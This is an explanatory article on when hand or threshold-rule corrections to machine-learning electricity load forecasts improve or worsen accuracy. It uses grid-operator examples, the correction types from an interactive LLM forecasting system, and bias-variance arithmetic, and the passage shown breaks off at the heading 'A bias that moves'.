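# Correcting machine-learning electricity load forecasts by hand or by threshold rule: when it helps and when it harms

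## Load forecasts, their errors and the people who change them

A load forecast is an estimate of how much electricity the customers on a power system will use at a given time, usually hour by hour for the next several days. Engineers call this demand the load and measure it in megawatts (MW). Grids store little of the energy they carry, so generation has to match load at every moment. Grid operators use the forecast to decide which power plants to have ready. Machine-learning models now do much of the forecasting, but control-room staff often change the result before anyone uses it, which sometimes makes it more accurate and sometimes less.

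The day-ahead and real-time forecasts matter most. Operators plan from the day-ahead forecast, which covers each hour of the next day. ISO New England, which runs the grid in six northeastern US states, publishes a *Three Day System Demand Forecast* (2026) with hourly figures for the current day and the next two, updated at 6 and 10 each morning. The real-time forecast covers the coming minutes and hours, and operators use it to adjust the plan during the day. Operators increasingly need both forecasts to account for net load, which is load minus wind and solar output, because other power plants must supply that amount.

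### How a model learns to forecast

Most models forecast load from past load, the calendar and a weather forecast. Temperature and humidity drive heating and air conditioning. The rest of the load follows a regular pattern by hour, weekday and season, which holidays disrupt. Elizabeth Anastasio, a meteorologist at PJM, the grid operator for all or part of thirteen eastern and midwestern US states, says in PJM's *Daily Load Forecasts Show Larger Grid Picture* that Thanksgiving resembles no other day of the year. The weather input is itself a forecast, so its errors carry over into the load forecast.

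A machine-learning model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. To train it, engineers enter the inputs for a past hour, compare the output with the actual load, adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this over years of data. Because load was high on humid afternoons in that data, the trained model forecasts higher load for humid afternoons, even though no one wrote a rule saying so.

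Triebe, Passow and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes*, built a model of this kind with staff of MISO, which runs the grid in parts of fifteen US states. The model adds together a slow trend; daily, weekly and yearly cycles; the effects of the last 15 days of load and of the temperature forecast; and an offset for holidays. They trained it on data from 2018 through 2020 and tested it on the first nine months of 2021. Its average error across 37 utility areas was 4.21%, compared with 9.46% for repeating the load from 48 hours earlier.

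A machine-learning model is weakest when its training data are sparse or out of date. Heat waves, extreme cold and hurricanes are rare, so the data contain few examples of them, and Wang's *Why Your Lights Stay On* calls adaptation to extreme weather an open question. Data also become outdated as demand grows. *Forecasting Forum* (2026), a presentation by California's grid operator, CAISO, describes a model trained on data from 2022 onward while large new customers keep connecting. Load was lower in the training years, so the forecasts tend to be too low.

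### Measuring the error

A forecast's error is the actual load minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. (PJM plots it with the opposite sign.) The figures below are invented and represent one late afternoon on a mid-sized system.

| Hour starting | Forecast (MW) | Actual (MW) | Error (MW) | Absolute error (MW) | Absolute error, % of actual | Squared error (MW²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
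| 15:00 | 19,800 | 20,000 | +200 | 200 | 1.00 | 40,000 |
| 16:00 | 21,200 | 21,000 | −200 | 200 | 0.95 | 40,000 |
| 17:00 | 20,900 | 22,000 | +1,100 | 1,100 | 5.00 | 1,210,000 |
| 18:00 | 20,900 | 21,000 | +100 | 100 | 0.48 | 10,000 |
| Average | | | +300 | 400 | 1.86 | 325,000 |

The bias is the average of the errors with their signs kept. Here it is +300 MW, so these forecasts ran low on average. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average with the signs dropped, 400 MW. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the same average in percentages, 1.86%, which allows comparison between systems of different sizes. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, about 570 MW. It exceeds the MAE because squaring gives the large error at 17:00 far more weight than the other three. The RMSE therefore suits an operator who can absorb many small errors more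 easily than one large one.

Random error is the scatter that remains around the bias, with no pattern that anyone could have used in advance. Adding 300 MW to every hour's forecast in the table changes the errors to −100, −500, +800 and −200 MW. This removes the bias and lowers the RMSE to about 485 MW, but the MAE is still 400 MW, and two of the four hours are worse than before. Nearly all of the +300 MW average error came from a single hour, and four hours are far too few to tell a lasting bias from random error in one afternoon.

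Real forecasts contain some lasting error. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) cites two 2025 studies of the day-ahead forecasts that European grid operators publish, one by Möbius and colleagues and one by Girolimetto and Di Fonzo. Möbius and colleagues corrected the forecasts using only their past errors, which would not have worked if those errors had been purely random.

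For a large system, a typical day-ahead error is now around 2%. Smoker and Kimmel (2026), in *System Operations Report*, put PJM's average error for July 2026 at 1.60% over all hours and 1.77% at the daily peak. On a load of 120,000 MW, 1.6% is about 1,900 MW, the output of two large power plants. CAISO reports a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) near 2.3% since 1 May 2026 for the areas in its extended day-ahead market. These figures are not exactly comparable because operators score forecasts issued at different times. PJM charts its daily peak errors using the forecast from 6 p.m. the evening before, while MISO uses the one from 2 p.m. In Texas, ERCOT's *System Operations Update* (2026) tracks errors in day-ahead net load instead, with a goal of a 4,000 MW mean absolute error.

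A monthly average also hides large errors on individual days. PJM's peak-hour error passed 3% on seven days that July. The forecast was too high on three of them and too low on four, and Smoker and Kimmel attribute all seven errors to the weather. On one of the four days when the peak forecast was more than 3% too low, the signed hourly errors nearly cancelled out, leaving a net error of 0.05%.

### From the model to the power plants

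In New England one person, the forecaster on duty, takes the forecast from the models to publication, following ISO New England's written procedure *Create Demand Forecast* (2023), valid through December 2025. The forecaster compares several vendors' weather forecasts and checks how accurate each has been over the past seven days. The forecaster then consults neural networks, some of which give more weight to the last two days of load and weather, while others weight the recent past more evenly. Another program finds up to five similar past days, and the forecaster adjusts their load for growth and weather differences. The forecaster then gives every model a weight, compares the blend with the previous day's forecast, makes manual adjustments "as necessary" and publishes the result. A colleague reviews it daily.

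So forecasters use judgement well before the step labelled manual adjustment. The base forecast is the model's output before anyone changes it, the final forecast is the one people use, and a correction is any change in between. In a control room like this one, the base forecast can be hard to identify. A forecaster who prefers yesterday's figures may even give them a weight of one and every model a weight of zero.

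The final forecast sets the target for supply. Many plants need hours to start. In PJM, a plant paid to be available may take 48 hours to start, or may have to run for at least 96 hours once it is on (Romero Luna, 2026, *Winter Storm Fern*). Operators therefore have to choose which plants to start, a decision called unit commitment, long before they know the load.

The forecast also affects prices. In 2025 ISO New England changed its day-ahead market so that the region would have the resources to meet the load forecast (ISO New England, *2026 Regional Electricity Outlook*, 2026). If the market clears less physical supply than the forecast calls for, it buys further obligations from generators to close the gap. This requirement has its own price, which is charged to customers' load and paid on all the physical supply that cleared. The price averaged $29.54 per megawatt-hour in January 2026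 and $0.48 in June (George, *System & Market Operations Report*, 2026). On a tight winter day, adding a few hundred megawatts to the forecast can therefore raise the cost of all the physical supply that cleared, not just the added megawatts.

Operators hold reserve against the remaining forecast error. Reserve is capacity that can raise or lower its output at short notice. CAISO aims for its day-ahead imbalance reserve to cover the uncertainty 90% of the time. In June 2026 its upward and downward requirements both covered the uncertainty more often than that, so it was holding more reserve than its target called for.

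On June 11, 2026, New England's grid operator raised its load forecast and acted on the change within a few hours. In its morning report, at about 8 a.m., it had projected a peak of 21,500 MW and a surplus of 65 MW. Before noon, several generators failed, and the operator raised the load forecast to 22,150 MW because temperature and humidity were climbing. The failures and the higher forecast meant it had to commit two more generators, but the projected surplus was still zero. It declared an alert and curtailed some power contracts with neighbouring systems. Load peaked at 21,145 MW between 6 and 7 p.m.

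The morning forecast was 355 MW too high and the revised one was 1,005 MW too high, so the revision nearly tripled the error. The revision was still defensible, because George also lists loads above forecast among the causes of that day's trouble, and the procedure tells forecasters to update when load differs from the forecast by more than 400 MW and they expect the gap to last. George doesn't say how much of the extra 650 MW came from rerunning the models on newer weather data and how much came from the forecaster's manual changes.

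### What an error costs in each direction

When the forecast is too low, too few plants are running. The operator has to call on whatever can start quickly, which tends to be expensive, then use up reserves, and in the worst case disconnect customers. Wang writes that the results of an imbalance can include soaring costs, damaged equipment and widespread blackouts. An early drop in solar output raises net load just as a surge in demand does. On July 8, 2026, PJM's forecast for the peak hour was more than 3% too low, and more than 1,000 MW of solar faded earlier than forecast. Smoker and Kimmel record five intervals of official shortage that evening. They attribute the shortage to the solar loss and a scheduled 1,000 MW swing in power flows, so the load forecast error was at most a partial cause.

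Forecasting too high costs money, though usually less dramatically than forecasting too low, because plants start up and burn fuel but turn out not to be needed. During a storm in late January 2026, PJM forecast load above its winter record of about 147,000 MW, but actual load stayed under 140,000 MW. According to Romero Luna of PJM's independent market monitor, PJM's possible explanations were that temperature forecasts were much too cold and that buildings closed for the storm. Over ten days, the day-ahead price averaged $362 per megawatt-hour, against $290 in real time. Uplift, which compensates generators when market prices do not cover the cost of running as instructed, came to $805 million. The high forecast was not the only cause of these costs. PJM had also scheduled plants early because some could not start in the cold and gas supplies were uncertain. Despite the error during the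 storm, Smith and Kimmel (2026), in *System Operations Report*, give an average error for that January of only 1.73%, about the same as in an ordinary month.

Over-forecasting can also leave the grid with too much generation. On July 7 and 8, 2016, a cold front kept New England's peak demand 2,371 MW and then 3,450 MW below forecast, and operators had to tell plants to cut output or shut down, according to ISO New England's *One factor rises above the rest when accurately predicting future energy use* (2016).

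Operators worry more about load exceeding the forecast than about load falling below it. ERCOT's *Forecast Variability Report* (2026) grades each coming day by how far load might exceed the forecast, with more than 3,000 MW counting as high risk, and by how far wind and solar output might fall short of their forecasts. It has no grade for load below the forecast. Because the risks are so uneven, some operators deliberately raise the load forecast to add a safety margin rather than to make it more accurate.

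### When a person changes the number

Operators defend human involvement in load forecasting. Anastasio says that dispatchers' knowledge and experience improve the forecast at PJM, but gives no figures. A grid operator's spokesperson told S&P Global (2023) that human forecasters use machine-learning models but produce the final forecast themselves. Triebe and colleagues describe operators who adjust for a model's internal biases and for outside influences that it leaves out, sometimes under stress and with little time. Forecasting software is starting to include tools for such adjustments. The system in *Large Language Model-Empowered Interactive Load Forecasting* (2025) lets users overwrite single values, or scale the forecast when predicted load or temperature passes a threshold.

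A correction that supplies something the model lacks looks the same, when it is made, as one that adds noise or a new bias. During the cold spell of December 12–16, 2025, temperatures in PJM's region were lower than forecast, and PJM's *Cold Weather Operations* (2026) lists load forecasting among the challenges. A forecaster who concluded that cold weather calls for a higher load forecast would have made the error in the following January worse. One who knew that January that offices and schools were closing, and lowered the forecast by a few thousand megawatts, would have added real information. Both would have had a reason that sounded good. The outcome of a single day doesn't distinguish them either, because a change in the weather can make a well-founded correction wrong, and a baseless one can be right by luck.

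## Four ways to correct a forecast: overrides, time windows and two kinds of threshold

Yu Zuo, Dalin Qin and Yi Wang define four ways to correct a forecast in *Large Language Model-Empowered Interactive Load Forecasting*, which describes an experimental system that a user runs by typing requests in ordinary language. Five software agents, each the language model GPT-4o with its own instructions, divide the work. One communicates with the user, and another runs the trained forecasting model and applies any correction the user requests. Conventional models such as regressions and small neural networks produce the load forecasts, rather than GPT-4o. The user decides what to correct and by how much.

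In the formulas below, F is the base forecast for one hour, and λ is the correction as a fraction of F, so +0.05 raises the forecast by 5% and −0.10 cuts it by 10%. θ is a threshold, and φ is an outside variable such as temperature.

| Correction | Final forecast | Hours it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Override | v, a value the user chooses | Hours the user picks |
| Time-window scaling | (1 + λ) × F | Hours the user picks |
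| Load-threshold scaling | (1 + λ) × F | Every hour in which F ≥ θ |
| External-variable scaling | (1 + λ) × F | Every hour in which φ ≥ θ |

In all other hours the final forecast is simply F.

### What the user has to know

An override requires the most knowledge from the user, who must know the load in megawatts and not only that the model is wrong. If a steelworks tells the control room that it will shut down a 300 MW furnace at 17:00, the user has good reason to subtract 300 MW from the forecast but still doesn't know what the total load will be. Business forecasting software often has an option for this case. In SAS's *Override Calculator*, for example, a user can add or subtract a number of units instead of setting a value. A true override discards the model's figure for the hour, including what the weather forecast and recent load contributed to it. It doesn't change the neighbouring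 hours, so overriding a single hour can leave a spike in a smooth curve.

To use time-window scaling, the user needs to know when the load will depart from its usual pattern and by roughly what proportion. Inside the window, the final forecast keeps the model's daily shape. If the base forecast is 5% higher at 18:00 than at 17:00, the final forecast is too, although a 10% cut reduces a rise of 1,000 MW to 900 MW. Australia's market operator, AEMO, also corrects by period. Its system produces a new forecast every half hour and normally runs without intervention, but according to AEMO's *Load Forecasting* (2023), staff check every region daily and manually adjust any period in which the forecast looks unreasonable.

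Unlike overrides and time windows, the two threshold rules, once written, change hours that nobody has looked at. To write a load-threshold rule, the user must know whether the model tends to forecast too low or too high when its own forecast is high. Learning this takes many past cases, and measuring bias above a threshold is harder than it looks. Because the predicted load triggers the rule, it can't correct a peak that the model missed. If the base forecast is 19,000 MW and the load turns out to be 22,000 MW, a rule set at 20,000 MW does nothing. Zuo, Qin and Wang suggest this kind of scaling for high or low load, but their formula covers only high load. A rule for nights with low load would need the opposite inequality.

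External-variable scaling is the easiest to misuse. Most load models already take temperature into account, so the user has to know that the model responds too weakly to it. If the model already responds correctly, a rule that adds 5% above 35°C will make the forecast 5% too high. A one-degree error in the temperature forecast can also wrongly switch the rule on or off.

*Temperature-load sensitivity study for adjusting MISO day-ahead load forecast* (2016) describes how MISO's operators checked the output of commercial forecasting software every day and corrected the discrepancies they expected by hand, using studies of how load responds to temperature to size the corrections. A sensitivity in megawatts per degree gives a bigger correction for a bigger difference in temperature, whereas the threshold rule in the table adds the same percentage at 35°C and at 42°C.

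### Retraining, new inputs and reserve

A correction does not change the model, so the model will repeat the error when the same conditions recur. Retraining changes the model's parameters and can alter its forecast for every hour. A correction is faster, because one phone call from a steelworks can justify it, while retraining needs a supply of past examples. Rerunning an unchanged model on newer weather data produces a new base forecast, so it is neither a correction nor retraining.

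Adding an input lets the model learn the size of an effect from past data. AEMO, for example, gives its models public holidays, school holidays and daylight saving as inputs. Zuo, Qin and Wang's system also lets the user intervene before training, by giving more weight to errors at certain hours, in certain weather or in one direction. These options change what the model learns from years of data, whereas the similar-looking corrections in the table rely on one person's estimate of the right percentage.

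Reserve is the easiest of these to confuse with a correction, because holding more reserve and raising the forecast both get more power plants ready. But holding reserve leaves the forecast unchanged and pays for capacity in case it is wrong. ESIG (2024), an association of power-system engineers, published answers on CAISO's imbalance reserves explaining that uncertainty about load and renewables had forced operators to schedule conservatively. The new reserve covers that uncertainty inside the market "rather than through manual operator actions".

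AEMO uses the same arithmetic as time-window scaling, but for a different purpose. It multiplies its central forecast, which load has a 50% chance of exceeding, by a factor to get a higher forecast that load has only a 10% chance of exceeding. The factor can differ for every half hour, and AEMO bases it on past loads and forecasts. AEMO keeps the central forecast and uses it to set generation targets, while the higher one goes into the reserve calculation alongside it. An operator who scaled up the central forecast itself would no longer have a figure for the load they expected.

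### Memorial Day and Typhoon Saola

Zuo, Qin and Wang illustrate their corrections with two days. The first is Monday, 26 May 2014, which was Memorial Day, a US public holiday. Their data came from a 2014 forecasting competition and contained no holiday information, so the model forecast an ordinary Monday and its daytime figures were too high. Cutting the forecast by 10% after 6 a.m. brought it closer to the actual load on their chart, but they give no error figure.

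A holiday input would probably have dealt with this. Ziel (2018), in *Modeling public holidays in load forecasting*, lists several established techniques, including treating holidays as Sundays and removing them from the data. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) points out that most holidays come once a year, so a model has few examples to learn from. Zuo, Qin and Wang used data from 2013 and 2014, which contain just one earlier Memorial Day. But Memorial Day is easier to model than a fixed-date holiday because it always falls on a Monday, and holidays tied to a weekday usually have a stable effect on load. The effect of fixed-date holidays is less stable. For example, Germany's Labour Day, on 1 May, made almost no difference in 2016, when it fell on a Sunday.

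A holiday marker used as an input can also improve forecasts for the days after the holiday, which the 10% cut can't do. The models in the experiment could use the past week's load as an input, so Monday's low load feeds into the forecasts for the following days, and a model without the marker may forecast Tuesday too low. Ziel (2021), in *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*, observes that handling holidays well can improve forecasts for ordinary days too. Forecasting for an unnamed city with no holiday calendar, Ziel picked out likely holidays by eye, estimated their effect and trained the models on load with that effect removed. The method came third in an international competition, in a statistical tie with the top two.

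In the second case, Typhoon Saola struck the Chinese province of Guangdong on 1 September 2023 and disrupted normal activity after 15:00. The model's data included humidity, precipitation and holidays, with no obvious input missing, but it still forecast far too much load. Cutting the forecast by 10% after 15:00 lowered the mean absolute percentage error from 6.99% to 3.28%. More training data would not easily have fixed this, because typhoons this severe are rare. Shenzhen, one of the province's largest cities, issued its top typhoon alert that day for only the second time in five years, according to Shenzhen Government Online.

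A user could have known about the shutdown on the day itself. EyeShenzhen (2023) reported that an emergency order issued that morning would suspend all work, businesses and markets in the city from 4 p.m. and public transport from 7 p.m. But the experiment used forecasts made 24 hours ahead, so the forecast for 4 p.m. was made at 4 p.m. the day before, before the order was issued. A user correcting it then would have had to rely on the storm's predicted track. Zuo, Qin and Wang do not say when the adjustment was made or why it was 10%. If someone chose 10% after seeing the actual load, the result shows that a good correction existed, but little about whether an operator would have found it.

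The only evidence for the four corrections comes from two hand-picked days, both corrected with a time window. Neither threshold rule was tested, and there is no example of a user cutting the forecast for a storm that then missed. The typhoon case does show that a crude correction can remove more than half of a large error when an event is very rare in the model's training data.

The same experiment also produced accuracy gains over whole datasets, but these came from letting a user guide the search for a base forecasting model, before any forecasts were corrected, so they are not evidence about corrections. In one search, the user noticed around the 60th trial that results had stalled and redirected the search to neglected types of neural network. Compared with the average of five automated searches, user guidance lowered the percentage error from 2.24% to 2.06% on the competition data and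 from 3.08% to 2.96% in Guangdong.

### The jump at a threshold

Both threshold rules have the fault of making the final forecast jump at the threshold, whether or not the user is right about the load. For example, if a rule raises every forecast at or above 20,000 MW by 5%, a base forecast of 19,990 MW stays the same, while one of 20,010 MW becomes 21,010.5 MW. The gap between them grows from 20 MW to 1,020.5 MW, and no final forecast can fall between 20,000 and 21,000 MW.

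If those two figures are for consecutive hours, the final forecast contains a steep ramp that nobody expects. If they are successive forecasts for the same hour, the published figure jumps by about 1,000 MW although the model's output has barely changed. If the rule subtracts 5% instead of adding it, the 20,010 MW forecast drops to 19,009.5 MW while the 19,990 MW forecast stays the same, so the higher base forecast gives the lower final forecast.

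Sudden steps have caused trouble in California, where control-room staff adjust the load figure in the real-time market by hand. CAISO's *Imbalance Conformance Enhancements* (2018) gives the example of an operator who has 30 minutes to make a 500 MW correction but typically enters it all at once, for lack of a tool to spread it out. The market software then has to find 500 MW in a single five-minute run. If the available plants can't ramp that fast, the software registers a shortage that doesn't physically exist, and the price could rise to a penalty level, at that time $1,000 per megawatt-hour.

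CAISO already had a limiter that trimmed such adjustments to what the plants could deliver. It redesigned the limiter to depend mainly on how much the adjustment changed from one interval to the next, and its market monitor supported the redesign in comments published by CAISO (2018). The redesign took effect on 27 February 2019, according to CAISO's *Imbalance conformance enhancements*. An hourly day-ahead forecast gives plants much more time than a five-minute market run, so a false ramp in the hourly forecast should do less damage. It could still lead an operator to line up fast-starting plants unnecessarily.

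The jump is easy to remove. Instead of scaling the whole forecast, the rule can scale only the part above the threshold:

final forecast = F + k × max(0, F − θ)

Here max(0, F − θ) is the amount by which the forecast exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. The correction is zero at θ and grows as the forecast rises above it. However, k is not the same as the old percentage, as the table shows for a threshold of 20,000 MW.

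| Base forecast (MW) | Step rule, +5% | Continuous, k = 0.05 | Continuous, k = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19,990 | 19,990 | 19,990 | 19,990 |
| 20,010 | 21,010.5 | 20,010.5 | 20,015.5 |
| 21,000 | 22,050 | 21,050 | 21,550 |
| 22,000 | 23,100 | 22,100 | 23,100 |

Keeping the 5% gives a correction of 100 MW at 22,000 MW, compared with 1,100 MW under the old rule. Matching the old correction there requires k = 0.55. Each extra megawatt in the base forecast above the threshold then adds 1.55 MW to the final forecast, so the rule also magnifies the model's random errors in that range. A negative k lowers the forecast, but k should not go below −1, because a higher base forecast would then again give a lower final one.

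The same form works for an outside variable. For temperature, the correction is k, in megawatts per degree, times the number of degrees above a threshold. Ziel's 2021 model uses terms of this form as inputs, with ten thresholds for each weather variable and slopes estimated from the data. If the bend in the load's response to heat is lasting, it is better to include it in the model than to add a rule afterwards.

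Correcting a forecast only within a time window also creates a sudden jump where the window starts and ends. On a 20,000 MW system, a 10% cut that begins at 3 p.m. lowers the forecast by 2,000 MW from one hour to the next. In Shenzhen, work stopped at 4 p.m. and public transport at 7 p.m., so load probably fell in stages. Phasing in the cut over a few hours would avoid the sudden drop.

### Corrections that pile up or go stale

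When two rules can apply to the same hour, their order can change the forecast. Suppose one rule adds 5% when forecast load is at least 20,000 MW, and another adds 4% when the temperature is at least 35°C. On a 35°C afternoon, the base forecast is 19,500 MW. If the load rule runs first, it does nothing, and the temperature rule then raises the forecast to 20,280 MW. If the temperature rule runs first, the increase to 20,280 MW triggers the load rule, and the final forecast is 21,294 MW, which is 1,014 MW more than in the other order.

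Zuo, Qin and Wang's formulas do not specify the order in which to apply the triggers. Commercial software handles overlapping overrides in different ways. SAS lets the user calculate a percentage override on either the model's forecast or the final forecast, which includes any other overrides. In the demand-planning software of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, only the last override counts, and the user has to give a reason for each one. Testing every trigger against the base forecast would make their order irrelevant. But high load and high temperature on a summer afternoon are largely the same event, so a user who applies both rules may still correct for the heat twice.

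Overrides also become outdated when the model's forecast changes. Suppose that early in the morning a forecaster raises the 17:00 forecast from 20,900 to 21,500 MW because of a large public event. At 10:00, a hotter weather forecast raises the model's figure to 22,000 MW. The override stays at 21,500 MW, so a correction meant to add 600 MW now puts the forecast 500 MW below the model's. A percentage or fixed addition would have moved with the model's forecast. According to *Working with Overrides*, SAS's software prompts users to refresh their data and resubmit their overrides when a new model replaces the old one.

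Control-room operators also leave corrections in place. CAISO found that in about 80% of the five-minute intervals in 2017 with an active operator adjustment, the adjustment was unchanged from the interval before. Some of these adjustments will have been right, since an imbalance can easily last longer than five minutes. But conditions rarely stay constant for long, and CAISO concluded that large, round-number adjustments probably didn't match the needs of individual intervals.

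Retraining can also make a rule unnecessary, which is harder to notice. Suppose a model forecasts 21,000 MW on very hot days when the actual load is 22,050 MW, and an operator corrects this with a rule that raises the forecast by 5%. The next spring, engineers retrain the model on data that include the hot summer, and it now forecasts 22,050 MW without the rule. If nobody removes the rule, the final forecast is about 23,150 MW, an error slightly larger than the original and in the opposite direction.

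This can happen without any retraining. By the third day of a heat wave, the New England neural networks that give extra weight to the last two days of load may already have made up much of the shortfall that a rule was meant to cover. A forecaster at ISO New England who gives some weight to the previous forecast can likewise count part of a manual adjustment twice, if that forecast already includes the adjustment and the forecaster makes it again. A forecaster can avoid this only by recording the base forecast and every correction separately, with the reason for each correction.

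### Totals that no longer add up

Operators often forecast load by area, and the area forecasts have to add up to the total. AEMO, for example, builds its Queensland forecast from separate forecasts for the north, centre and south of the state. The three still add up to the state total if they are all scaled by the same percentage, but not if an override or threshold rule changes only the total.

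For example, forecasts of 1,000, 1,500 and 5,500 MW for three areas total 8,000 MW. If an operator raises the southern area from 5,500 to 5,800 MW and the total is free to change, it rises to 8,300 MW. If someone has fixed the total at 8,000 MW, the other two areas must lose 300 MW between them, an unintended cut of 12% to their combined load. The location of the load matters because transmission lines into each area have limited capacity.

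Business forecasters have the same problem with products and sales regions. SAS's *Working with Override Conflicts* explains that when a user overrides a total, the software splits the override among the series below it and reports any conflict with values that users have locked. SAS's *Lock and Unlock Overrides* warns that unresolved conflicts can leave parts of the hierarchy unreconciled. CAISO's market spreads an operator's adjustment across the system in fixed proportions, which is sensible for an error that affects the whole system. If a typhoon shut one city, this method would apply much of the reduction to places where load hadn't changed.

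Statistical methods known as reconciliation make forecasts add up. They usually change every forecast in the hierarchy a little, including any that an expert has corrected. In *Optimal reconciliation with immutable forecasts*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2022) devised a version that holds chosen values fixed and adjusts the rest, giving more weight to forecasts with a better record. The user can't fix every value, because with a total and two areas, fixing any two determines the third. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on online sales and Wikipedia page views, not on electricity. They proved that it introduces no bias if the input forecasts are unbiased. A hand-corrected area forecast that is 300 MW too high doesn't meet that condition, and holding it fixed will pass its error to the total or the neighbouring areas.

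## When a correction lowers the error: systematic and random error

A correction to a single forecast lowers the error if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of the error. Suppose the base forecast for 17:00 is 20,000 MW and the load turns out to be 20,400 MW. Adding 400 MW would have removed the error, and adding any other amount below 800 MW would have reduced it. Adding exactly 800 MW would have left the forecast 400 MW too high instead of 400 MW too low, and adding more would have made the error larger than with no correction.

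In symbols, L is the actual load, F the base forecast and e = L − F the error. If A is the correction in megawatts, the final forecast is F + A and its error is e − A. The correction helps when

(e − A)² < e², which simplifies to A² < 2eA.

That is true only when A lies between 0 and 2e.

Alfeld and Barford, in *Targeted Residual Analysis for Improving Electric Load Forecasting*, noticed the same thing when they multiplied MISO's published forecasts by a correcting ratio. If the forecast is 100 and the actual load is 90, the ideal ratio is 0.9, but any ratio between 0.8 and 1.0, a range they call the "butter zone", improves on the original forecast. Their corrections lowered the mean squared error by roughly 20% over a year, although part of the error they removed came from MISO's edits to the published figures to allow for pumped storage, not from the model.

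A percentage cut lowers the error only if actual load falls below the base forecast by more than half the cut. A 10% cut moves the forecast from F to 0.90F, and the midpoint is 0.95F, so the cut forecast is closer to actual load only when load is below 0.95F. The 10% cut for Typhoon Saola would have helped in any hour when load was more than 5% below the base forecast.

The forecaster doesn't know e in advance but can use past errors to detect a lasting bias. How well this works can mostly be calculated.

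### A constant shift

Write each error as e = b + r, where b is the bias and r is the random part, which averages zero and has standard deviation σ, a measure of its typical size. Squaring gives b² + 2br + r². The middle term averages to zero, so the mean squared error (MSE), which is the square of the RMSE, is

MSE = b² + σ².

If the forecaster adds a constant shift c to every forecast, the MSE becomes (b − c)² + σ². The shift helps only if c lies between 0 and 2b, and it leaves σ² unchanged. In the four-hour example at the start of this reference, the bias of 300 MW contributed 90,000 to the MSE of 325,000, and σ² contributed the other 235,000. Adding 300 MW to every forecast removed the bias and left an RMSE of 485 MW, the lowest that any constant shift could have achieved.

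In real load forecasts, bias is often the smaller part of the error. *Enhancing Energy System Models Using Better Load Forecasts* (Möbius, Watermeyer and colleagues, 2023) examined published day-ahead forecasts for Germany and Luxembourg from 2016 to 2019. The forecasts were too low by 881 MW on average, and their errors had a standard deviation of about 2,150 MW. The bias accounted for only 14% of the MSE, and removing all of it would have lowered the RMSE from about 2,323 to 2,150 MW.

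Removing the bias would have helped even less in France. Kazmi and Tao, in *How good are TSO load and renewable generation forecasts*, report a mean error of −78 MW there and a mean absolute error of 917 MW, so the bias made up less than 1% of the MSE. For Germany they report a mean error of 2,082 MW and a mean absolute error of 2,436 MW, which would mean that the forecast was nearly always too low, but they suspect the data are faulty.

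The b in the formula is the bias over only the cases that the correction changes, and it can differ a lot from the overall bias. Möbius and colleagues found that the German forecasts were too low on weekdays and too high on Saturdays, so adding 881 MW to every hour would have made the Saturday forecasts worse.

The same reasoning applies to a storm that may not arrive. Suppose that, on days with a certain kind of storm warning, load has a 30% chance of coming in 10% below forecast and a 70% chance of matching it. The bias on such days is −3% of the forecast. A 3% cut gives the lowest MSE, any cut below 6% lowers it, and the full 10% cut more than doubles it. The 3% cut makes the forecast worse on seven days out of ten but still lowers the MSE, because it reduces the large errors on the other three.

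### The cost of estimating the bias

So far the forecaster has known b exactly. In practice the forecaster averages n past errors and uses the result as the shift. If the errors are independent of one another, that average misses the true bias by a random amount with variance σ²/n, which goes straight into the corrected forecast:

expected MSE after correction = σ² + σ²/n.

Without the correction, the expected squared error was σ² + b². The correction therefore helps on average only if the true bias is larger than σ/√n, which means n must be larger than σ²/b². The table shows this for a bias of 200 MW and a random error of 600 MW.

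| Past errors in the average | Expected MSE (MW²) | RMSE (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 400,000 | 632 |
| 4 | 450,000 | 671 |
| 9 | 400,000 | 632 |
| 36 | 370,000 | 608 |
| Bias known exactly | 360,000 | 600 |

When the bias is estimated from four past errors, the correction raises the RMSE, although the bias is real and the estimate is right on average. With nine past errors, the correction leaves the RMSE unchanged. Even knowing the bias exactly would lower the RMSE by only 5% here.

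In *Improving the expected accuracy of forecasts of future climate*, Jewson and Hawkins (2009) derive the same trade-off for predicted climate changes. Under their most cautious assumption about how far climate models share errors, they estimated that a forecast of no change in UK winter rainfall would beat the average of 14 models until about 2050. The models contained information, but the error in estimating the change outweighed it.

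A more flexible correction takes more data to fit. Blanc (2016), in *Bias–Variance Aware Integration of Judgmental Forecasts and Statistical Models*, calculates the minimum number of errors needed to fit a regression that both shifts and scales the forecast. This minimum is the random part of the MSE divided by the systematic part, plus three, so in the example above it would be 12 instead of nine. The formula assumes normally distributed data, and Blanc advises using substantially more errors when outliers are common.

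A forecaster who doesn't know b can't check the condition directly, but can at least ignore an estimate of b that is small compared with its uncertainty. *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2026) applies this idea to forecast intervals, with a method that makes no correction until the estimated bias leaves a band around zero. On stable data, the band blocked more than 96% of corrections.

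### Why 36 hours are not 36 errors

In these formulas, n is the number of independent errors, and errors in neighbouring hours are far from independent. If the forecast is 800 MW too low at 14:00 because the day is hotter than expected, it will probably be too low by about as much at 15:00, and the forecaster learns almost nothing more about the lasting bias from the second error. Kazmi and Tao found this persistence, called autocorrelation, in the load forecast errors of all 16 European countries they studied.

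*Accounting for Autocorrelation* gives a common approximation for the number of independent errors that a run of n is worth:

effective n = n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between one error and the next. If ρ is 0.9 from hour to hour, 36 consecutive hours are worth about 1.9 independent errors. In the example above, a shift based on those 36 hours would raise the RMSE of later forecasts from 632 to about 742 MW. Breaking even would take 171 hours, or about a week, and matching the 36 independent errors in the table would take four weeks.

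Splitting the data leaves even fewer observations for each estimate. Möbius and colleagues estimate a separate bias for each of the 168 hours of the week, which suits errors that differ between, say, Tuesday evening and Saturday morning. But each hour occurs only 52 times a year. With a standard deviation of 2,150 MW, the standard error σ/√n is about 300 MW even if the weeks are independent, so one year of data isn't enough to correct a smaller hourly bias.

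### A bias that moves

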